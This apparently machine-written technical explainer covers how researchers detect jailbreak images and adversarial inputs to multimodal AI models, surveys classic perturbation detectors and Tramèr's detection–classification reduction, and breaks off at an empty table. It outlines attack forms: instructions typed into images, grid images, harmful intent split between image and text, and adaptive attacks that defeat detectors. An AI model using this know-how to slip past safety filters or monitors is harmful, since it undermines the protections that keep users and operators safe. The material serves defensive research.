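# Detecting unrestricted semantic adversarial inputs to multimodal AI models

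## Adversarial inputs with no limit on how they look

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The textbook example is a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, which people still see as a cat but an image classifier (a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) labels "dog". Multimodal models are language models that accept images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text. Attackers can also use images to jailbreak these models, which means getting them to produce content that their safety training or rules would have them refuse.

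A jailbreak image can be a typed instruction, a generated scene or a plain photograph, and it need not resemble any particular normal picture. This makes defense difficult because many existing detectors look for the traces that small alterations leave in an otherwise normal image. A detector scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold.

### How a multimodal model takes in an image

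A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists. All further computation uses these lists, so an image must also be converted into a series of them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, flattens each patch into a row of numbers and maps that row to a first embedding. A transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, then combines information across all the patches, so each embedding reflects the overall layout as well as local detail. The result is a sequence of visual tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$, each a vector of $d$ numbers.

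These vectors still have to fit the language model. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, a small network compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token of the right width, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 896 × 896 / (16 × 16 × 4) = 784 visual tokens for an image 896 pixels square. Google's Gemma 3 uses fewer tokens. Its encoder divides an image of the same size into 4,096 patches, averages them down to 256 and passes those through a linear map into the language model, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

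The visual tokens then take their place in the same sequence as the text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, write the combined input as

$$x = [\phi(I), \tau(U)],$$

where $\phi(I)$ stands for the visual tokens of image $I$ and $\tau(U)$ for the tokens of the user's text $U$. In this common layout the image comes first and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The visual tokens therefore contain nothing about the question, and the last token of the prompt is the earliest point at which the model has combined the picture with the whole request.

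Words drawn in a picture reach the language model as visual tokens, so a filter that scans only the typed prompt will miss them. Because pixel values vary almost continuously, an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how to change each pixel to push the output in a chosen direction. This is harder with text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

### Small changes within a limit

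Research on adversarial images grew up around classifiers and tiny changes. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, write the altered image as $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original and $\delta$ the perturbation. A norm measures the size of $\delta$. The $L_0$ norm counts how many values changed, $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. For a classifier $f$ and an image whose right label is $y$, a norm-bounded adversarial example under $L_\infty$ satisfies

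$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses $\epsilon = 8/255$ as its example of a classic limit. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value change by at most 8, or about 0.031 when the values are scaled to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In a colour image 896 pixels square, all 2.4 million values may change this much at once, and a person will usually notice little.

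Limiting the size of the change lets researchers judge a classifier's answers on altered images that nobody has labelled, because a small enough change presumably leaves the original label correct. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, presents this norm-bounded setting as a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and warns against treating it as a model of real-world security. Rando and colleagues describe robustness as still largely unsolved even in this setting.

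### Removing the limit

Real attackers seldom have a reason to respect such a limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this criticism of most work on defences against small perturbations, and proposed sorting attacks by what the attacker may submit. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect. A milder rule permits any change that preserves the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television, because viewers will accept that as long as they can see the fight. Looser rules allow any input that looks real to people, or any input with the right content, such as a picture of any cat. Under the loosest rule, the attacker may submit anything.

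In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for image classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. A defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and an attacker with full access to the model may submit any picture. The attack succeeds if all the human judges agree that the picture plainly shows, say, a bird, and the model confidently answers "bicycle". A defender is not penalized if the model abstains on strange pictures, but the model must also answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean images, which prevents it from abstaining on everything. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool. The rules set no norm bound on how far a picture may differ from an original, because its label comes from the judges' unanimous agreement instead of from the original.

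The meaning of "unrestricted" soon narrowed. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) invited large and visible modifications to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. But in the final round, five people compared each altered picture with its original and judged whether the meaning had survived and how good the picture still looked. The automatic scoring in earlier rounds also rewarded closeness to the original. The winning team searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, measured by the largest change to any pixel, which was in effect a norm-bounded attack with a flexible limit.

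Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turned the narrower sense into a formal definition, again for image classifiers. It starts from an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly and a transformation that no pixel-space norm defines. The transformed image $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- People give $x'$ the same label as $x$, meaning that the label most annotators would pick does not change.
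- The classifier gives $x'$ a different label from the human one.
- People find $x'$ about as real as unaltered images: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$. The rating $R_H$ runs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the tolerance $\Delta$ in their experiments is 0.2.

This definition requires an original image, so it excludes images made from scratch. It is also hard to meet. Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people on the output of six published attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models (a type of image generator). The output of all six failed to pass as unaltered.

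Suppose an attacker recolours a photograph of a sparrow bright purple and a classifier labels it "bicycle". This would break the defence in Brown and colleagues' contest, provided the judges agree that the picture obviously shows a bird. It probably would not count as an unrestricted adversarial input under the SCOOTER definition, because people can see that someone has altered the picture. Which rule is more sensible depends on whether someone checks the picture for tampering before it reaches the model. With a chatbot there is often no such check, because the attacker is the user and nobody else looks at the picture before the model answers. Jailbreaks therefore fit better under the broad definition, in which an unrestricted adversarial input is any input made to cause a failure, whether or not it is close to a particular benign input.

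### When the goal is a jailbreak

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples. Jailbreaks and attacks on classifiers are related, but researchers could take two things for granted with classifiers that they can't with language models.

An unrestricted adversarial input may have no clean original to compare it with. For a classifier, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the output but is not an attack, so researchers had to require that the picture stay the same in the relevant respect. A harmful answer, by contrast, is unacceptable whatever the input, and Rando and colleagues conclude that no comparable bound on jailbreaks makes sense. Their argument is mainly about text, but it seems to apply equally to images. An instruction typed on a white canvas is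 not a distorted version of an innocent canvas, so a detector cannot catch it by estimating how far it has moved from an original.

Researchers also lose a clear test of failure. They can check a label against the correct one, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the model's answer for set phrases; researchers now usually ask another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage will also get harmful text back without exposing any new weakness. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defences, therefore means little unless the reader knows how success was judged.

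### Three kinds of image input

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) observe in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that harmful intent can lie in the text, in the content of the image or in the relation between them. For attacks that use images, it helps to distinguish optimised noise, text or diagrams drawn in the picture, and image–text pairs that are harmful only in combination.

Among inputs with no limit on how they look, optimised noise most resembles the older attacks. The attacker uses calculations on a model to adjust the pixels step by step until the image tends to draw out harmful answers. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for multimodal models on such images, with changes to each pixel value limited to 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255, and also with no limit. Noise without a limit can change a picture beyond recognition and still contain no message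 that a person could read. Such an image is unrestricted but not semantic, because a semantic adversarial input works through its meaning or visible content. An input can also be semantic but restricted, such as a recoloured photograph that must still pass as unaltered.

A request drawn in the image as text or diagrams is readable by people as well as by the model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes how a model's ability to read text in images, meant for understanding scenes, becomes a weakness if the model scrutinises that text less than typed text. The typed part of the message can be bland. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes the benchmark FigStep as safe text with an unsafe image because the accompanying sentence gives instructions without stating the unsafe intent.

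Chen, Dawoud and colleagues ran 313 harmful requests against five multimodal models, using four families of attack image that included writing on a blank canvas, grids of small pictures and scenes related to the request. Sent alone, the requests rarely succeeded on most of the models, and adding a harmless, unrelated picture made little difference. The attack images raised the success rate substantially. In the grid attack, neither pixel entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) nor compressed file size reliably separated the attack's tiles from harmless photographs of the same size.

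In the combined case, the text and the image are each safe but the result is unsafe, which *Transfer Safety Awareness* writes as $S_tS_i \to U$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking how to serve a dish, which is harmless when the photograph shows fresh food and harmful when it shows spoiled food. Asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. A monitor that checks only the photograph will therefore flag innocent questions, and one that checks only the wording will miss the dangerous one. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) similarly describes a benign question that implies harm only together with the image. *UniSAFE* includes a variant in which the image contains one part of a harmful instruction and the text contains the rest. The photograph in the food example can be entirely genuine, so there may be no tampering to detect.

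### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and flags $x$ if $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. In an invented example, five attacks score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and ten benign inputs score 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

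| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 5) | TPR | Benign inputs flagged (of 10) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 80% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.28 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. A common way to choose the threshold is to start from the false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for text-only models, fixes a tolerable false-positive rate $\alpha$, scores a set of benign inputs, and places the threshold so that only a share $\alpha$ of them scores above it. In the example, a tolerance of 10% selects the row with threshold 0.65 and a TPR of 60%. Operators of large services would want a far lower rate, since even at an FPR of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless images a day would flag 10,000 of them.

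AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, and it summarises all thresholds in one number. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign input, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, the attack scores higher in 42 of the 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of an attack and a benign input, so the AUROC is 0.84.

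Jing and colleagues tested four detectors on noise attacks against multimodal models. Each detector's AUROC with no limit on the size of the noise was within 0.003 of its AUROC at a limit of 16/255, so removing the limit did not by itself make the noise harder to detect. This is another reason to distinguish "unrestricted" from "semantic", though the result is not evidence about images that contain no noise.

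AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those no operator would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors for text-only models that had a high AUROC for some families of attack but a low TPR at the thresholds that matter. The small example shows a mild form of this problem. Its detector has an AUROC of 0.84 but catches only two out of five attacks when no false alarms are allowed.

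All these figures depend on which attacks the testers used, and an adaptive attacker, who designs inputs with the detector in mind, can produce different figures. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker settles on a method first, the inputs follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. Once the method depends on the defender's own model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. They cite the early detectors of adversarial images for classifiers, many of which Carlini and Wagner broke. For language models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks could bypass most existing guardrails. Because of the same concern, Brown and colleagues required every defence in their contest to be open-source, so that attackers could study it before choosing their pictures.

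## How detectors of small image perturbations work

Detectors of small perturbations rely on the fact that an attacker must change a classifier's output a lot while changing each pixel only slightly. Some simplify the image and check whether the classifier's output stays roughly the same. Others compare the image, or the numbers the classifier computes from it, with a set of normal images and flag it if it differs too much. Researchers developed both approaches for image classifiers and tested them mainly on MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet.

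### Feature squeezing

Images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, so *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) removes some of it with operations called squeezers. One squeezer reduces colour depth to $i$ bits. It scales each colour value to the range from 0 to 1, multiplies it by $2^i - 1$, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by the same multiplier. With 5 bits the multiplier is 31, and every original value from 120 to 127 becomes 15/31. This removes an attacker's change from 120 to 126, but not one from 120 to 112, because 112 becomes 14/31. The other squeezers smooth the image. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated altered pixels, and non-local smoothing averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

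The detector runs the classifier on the original and on every squeezed version. Write $g(x)$ for the classifier's list of class probabilities and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ for the squeezers. The score is

$$s(x) = \max_j \, \| g(x) - g(q_j(x)) \|_1 .$$

This sum of absolute differences runs from 0 to 2. It reaches 2 when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of another afterwards. Xu and colleagues took the maximum across squeezers because different squeezers undo different attacks, and an operator doesn't know which attack to expect. The method relies on the assumption that squeezing reverses the effect of an attack but leaves predictions for normal images mostly unchanged.

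Setting the threshold requires only normal images. Xu and colleagues chose a value that at most 5% of their normal training images exceeded, which for ImageNet came to 1.2128. In an invented example with three classes, an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog":

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Fox | $L_1$ distance from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
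| As received | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | – |
| 5-bit colour | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Median smoothing | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| Non-local smoothing | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The distance for median smoothing is |0.05 − 0.80| + |0.90 − 0.12| + |0.05 − 0.08| = 1.56. This is the largest of the three distances and exceeds the threshold of 1.2128, so the detector flags the image. The same smoothing might change the output for an unaltered cat photograph from (0.92, 0.05, 0.03) to (0.78, 0.15, 0.07), a distance of 0.28. That photograph passes if the other squeezers change the output less. The threshold is fairly demanding, since a score of 1.2128 means that about 61% of the probability has moved between classes. The percentage is half the score because the $L_1$ distance counts moved probability twice, once in the class it leaves and once in the class it enters.

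On ImageNet, the combined detector flagged 86% of successful attacks at an FPR of 8.3%, with an AUROC of 0.942. It flagged 85% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 4.9%, and 98% on MNIST at 4.0%. These rates are averages across attacks, and the detector did much worse on some of them. It flagged only 43% of successful fast gradient sign method attacks on ImageNet and 21% on CIFAR-10, even though the method is old and crude, changing all the pixels in a single step. Xu and colleagues suspected that the detector missed these attacks because their perturbations were larger, and the squeezers are best at removing small ones.

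Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, though only on MNIST. Without any limit on the size of the change, it succeeded in 24% to 68% of cases, depending on which wrong label the attacker wanted. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases. They gave more weight to the second figure because many of the unlimited images were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious to people. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks at stronger settings readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

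### Distance from normal images in feature space

Almost all possible arrays of pixels look like static. Researchers often picture normal images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all such arrays. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off this surface because the attacker's changes don't match any natural variation in what the picture shows. They measured how far an image was from the surface in the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected the surface to be simpler than in pixel space.

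Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that this layer computes for image $x$, and let $X_t$ be the training images whose label $t$ is the one the classifier has just given to $x$. The kernel density estimate is

$$\hat{K}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left( -\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2} \right).$$

A training image very close to $x$ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. If the model labels an altered image of a cat "dog", the detector compares it with training images of dogs, and a low density suggests that it doesn't belong among them. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the contributions shrink with distance. The density drops to almost zero between training images if $\sigma$ is too small, and barely varies from one image to another if $\sigma$ is too large.

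Feinman and colleagues added a second score because density would miss an attack that landed very close to the wrong class. This score uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The detector runs the classifier 50 times with different parts off and measures how much the outputs vary. Together the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. They drew a normal point and an adversarial one with the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density, 0.92, but with the neighbours spread out differently. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) captures this difference by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows as a ball around the point expands.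 Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The estimated LID was about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

The estimate needs only the distances $r_1(x) \le \dots \le r_k(x)$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours among normal images:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)} \right)^{-1}.$$

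Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.50, 0.70, 0.87 and 1.00. The logarithms of these distances average −0.297, and the estimated dimension is the negative reciprocal of that average, about 3.4. If the distances are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, the estimate rises to about 22.6, because nearly equal distances are typical of a space with many dimensions. The detector relies on the assumption that an attacker who can adjust every pixel pushes the image off its own surface into a region with many more directions, where its nearest neighbours come from several different surfaces.

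The detector computes one LID score at each layer of the classifier, using the image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these scores into a probability that the image was attacked. Its training data must include attacked images. Ma and colleagues also included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so that the detector would not flag every noisy photograph. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.989 for the strongest attack they tried, compared with 0.938 for density and dropout combined. For the fast gradient sign method, the detector's AUROC was only 0.82.

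Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced neighbours with a summary of each class. They assumed that the classifier's features for each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. Such a model leads to class probabilities of the same mathematical form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which makes the assumption plausible without proving it. The distance from an image's features $f(x)$ to the nearest class is

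$$D(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. Take two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. An image that differs by 2 in only the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Ordinary distance would be the same for both images, although the second is far more unusual. Lee and colleagues computed the score at several layers and again used logistic regression to weight the layers.

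On one CIFAR-10 classifier, their AUROC for a strong optimised attack was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for LID. When the logistic regression was trained only on fast-gradient images, the figures fell to 0.939 and 0.775. LID's 0.822 is well below the 0.989 that Ma and colleagues reported for the same family of attack on the same dataset. The two teams used different classifiers and set-ups, and a gap this size suggests that a detector's AUROC on one network is weak evidence of how it would perform on another.

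### Reconstruction error

Another way to estimate how far an image lies from normal ones is to try to rebuild it. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a restricted internal representation and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder trains only on normal images. Its score for an image $x$ is the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \| x - ae(x) \|_p ,$$

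where $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt image and $p$ selects the norm. The detector rejects images whose error exceeds a threshold, which Meng and Chen set from normal images alone by fixing a tolerable FPR. The design assumes that normal images lie on a manifold and that an autoencoder trained on them will rebuild other inputs badly.

Because a small perturbation may produce only a small reconstruction error, Meng and Chen added a second detector that compares the classifier's probabilities for $x$ and for $ae(x)$. It works much like feature squeezing, but uses a trained network instead of fixed rules to simplify the image. An image that passes both checks then goes through an autoencoder, which is meant to remove any perturbation the detectors missed, before it reaches the classifier.

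Xu and colleagues compared MagNet and feature squeezing at matched false-positive rates (FPRs). On MNIST, at an FPR of 0.40%, MagNet flagged 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing flagged 79%. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 1.28%, MagNet flagged 50% and feature squeezing flagged 62%. Feature squeezing had flagged 85% on CIFAR-10 at its usual FPR of about 5%, so lowering the FPR reduced its detection rate by more than 20 percentage points. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites a finding that MagNet did worse on attacks that kept the $L_1$ size of the change small, even when the attacker didn't know MagNet was in use.

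MagNet performed much worse against attackers who knew its parameters. Meng and Chen argued that a classifier with any defence attached is a new classifier, and that unless it agrees with human judgement on almost all inputs, an attacker who knows all its parameters can look for its mistakes just as before. They therefore trained many different autoencoders and picked one at random, so that the attacker couldn't know which to prepare for. This raised accuracy on one strong attack from 0 to 80%, provided that the choice stayed secret.

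### The 2017 re-test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and tested them again on image classifiers. The ten included kernel density and dropout, but not feature squeezing, MagNet or the later LID and Mahalanobis methods. First they used a strong attack of their own whose images took no account of any detector. Then they attacked each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. These are some of the results:

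| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network trained on attacked images | MNIST: flagged 98%. CIFAR-10: flagged 70% only at an FPR of 40% | Evaded every time |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: flagged 81% at an FPR of 28% | Evaded with changes people can't see |
| Statistical components of the pixels | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
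| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, with changes people begin to notice |
| Dropout | Flagged 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with larger changes |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker did not try to evade them. The original tests had often relied on weak attacks. For example, in Carlini and Wagner's reproduction, the network that reads inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but it caught 81% of strong ones at a false positive rate too high for practical use.

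None of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested withstood an attacker who knew about it. They measured each detector's benefit by how much more an attacker had to change the image when the detector was in place. Five detectors forced no increase, three forced a slight one, and the other two helped only on simple images. The detector based on dropout worked best, forcing the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see them.

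The failures also undermined several properties thought to distinguish adversarial images. One detector relied on a real statistical difference in MNIST, where attacked digits put unusual weight on the minor principal components of the pixel data. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in normal images because each digit is centred on a blank background. Attacks changed these pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Kernel density was also less reliable there. The method assumes that adversarial images have a lower density than normal ones, but in 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph. A general statistical test couldn't distinguish attacked from normal CIFAR-10 images even with 10,000 of them to compare.

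Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. The detectors had mostly learned patterns produced by particular attacks. An intrinsic property may still exist, but researchers who propose one now need to test it against attackers who try to create adversarial images without it.

Even a failed adaptive attack can mislead, because the attack may have been poor. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector left 60% of the images detected, but a better one got 98% past it. Ma and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack on their LID detector failed in 95.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the layers used. Readers in 2018 had no good way to tell whether it failed because the detector was strong or because the attack was weak.

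### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying attacked images correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be converted into a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. This result gives researchers a way to judge claims that a detector is robust without building an attack.

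Here a detector $f_{\text{det}}$ is a classifier that may also reject an image, which Tramèr writes as the output $\bot$. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it labels the clean image correctly and never gives a wrong label nearby:

$$f_{\text{det}}(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{det}}(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ whenever } \ d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon .$$

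The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything. The classifier built from the detector has to label every image, and it treats a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
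3. If no such image exists, output a label at random.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to make $\hat{x}$, and that the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$. If step 1 produces a label, that label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Otherwise the search in step 2 must succeed, because the clean image $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may of course find some other image $x'$ first. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, takes care of this case:

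$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon .$$

So $x'$ also lies within $\epsilon$ of the original. The detector accepts $x'$, and it labels every image it accepts within that distance correctly. The classifier therefore outputs $y$ and never reaches step 3. This holds for every image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least the detector's robust accuracy at $\epsilon$.

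Suppose $\epsilon = 8/255$, so the detector tolerates changes of up to 8 levels, and an attacker on the new classifier may change each value by up to 4. If the attacker changes a red value from 120 to 124, the search covers values from 120 to 128. This range includes the original 120, and every value in it is within 8 levels of the original. The same holds for all the other values in the image at once, because $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value.

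Searching a whole CIFAR-10 image would mean checking roughly $10^{2931}$ candidates, because the image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values and most of them have nine options. This makes the classifier impractical to run, but it is useful for checking published results.

The construction resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to anything within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Ignoring running time, the option to reject therefore only doubles the size of the perturbation that can be handled.

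### What the published detectors would imply

If a team reports a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, the reduction turns it into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time, without extra training data, had about 79%. Researchers would have treated a claim of 90% for a classifier as a major breakthrough and examined it closely, but the detector looked to them like just another decent one.

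Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, the calculation added the share of false alarms, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors, and counted everything else as robust. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for attacks within an $L_2$ distance of 4, which leaves at least 56%. The best known classifier managed 10% at a distance of 2. In all, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a slow classifier more robust than the best then available. They included four of the methods already described:

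| Detector | Images and distance $\epsilon$ | Robust accuracy implied at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues' method | CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

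None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. More likely, most had measured detection of a fixed set of attacks, and the results don't apply to the worst image an attacker could find within the same distance. One MNIST detector reported good results at an $L_2$ distance of 8.9. The average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit is smaller than that, so an attacker allowed a distance of 8.9 could replace a 3 with a real 8.

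The detectors could still be as good as reported if an impossibly slow classifier can be more robust than a practical one, and Tramèr concedes that no proof rules this out. But the slow classifier learns from no more data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. The evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels) can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. Nobody had found a way to use extra computation at labelling time to achieve the kind of robustness these detectors implied.

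Defences with a mathematical guarantee offer some support for the reduction, since a weak attack can't inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. These results are close to what the reduction predicts.

### The need for a distance

The proof requires only that the distance obey the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as a case it doesn't cover. A patch is a conspicuous sticker-like region that an attacker adds to a scene, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. This count doesn't obey the triangle inequality, because two patches in different corners generally can't be combined into one patch no larger than their sum. The theorem applies even less to an instruction typed on a blank canvas, which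 has no original image to measure from. The reduction therefore gives no evidence on whether detecting such inputs is easier than classifying them or just as hard.

The detectors depend less on changes being small than the proof does. Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis scores compare an input with a population of normal ones, and they can be computed whether or not the input began as a normal picture. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to jailbreak prompts for language models, using features from several of the model's layers. The detector fits one mean and one covariance matrix to legitimate prompts and flags any prompt too far from them. Mahalanobis distance suits these features because they differ widely in variance and correlate strongly from layer to layer. The detector clearly separated the paper's own attack prompts from legitimate ones and also worked on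 other types of jailbreak.

The legitimate prompts in that work include both harmless and openly harmful requests. A high score therefore indicates that a prompt is unusual for the model, whatever its subject, and the detector would presumably not flag a harmful request in ordinary wording.

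## How those detectors perform once the size limit is removed

The older detectors look for side effects that arise when an attacker can change each pixel only slightly. An input with no size limit may not have those side effects:

| Detector | What it measures | Must an unrestricted input show it? |
|---|---|---|
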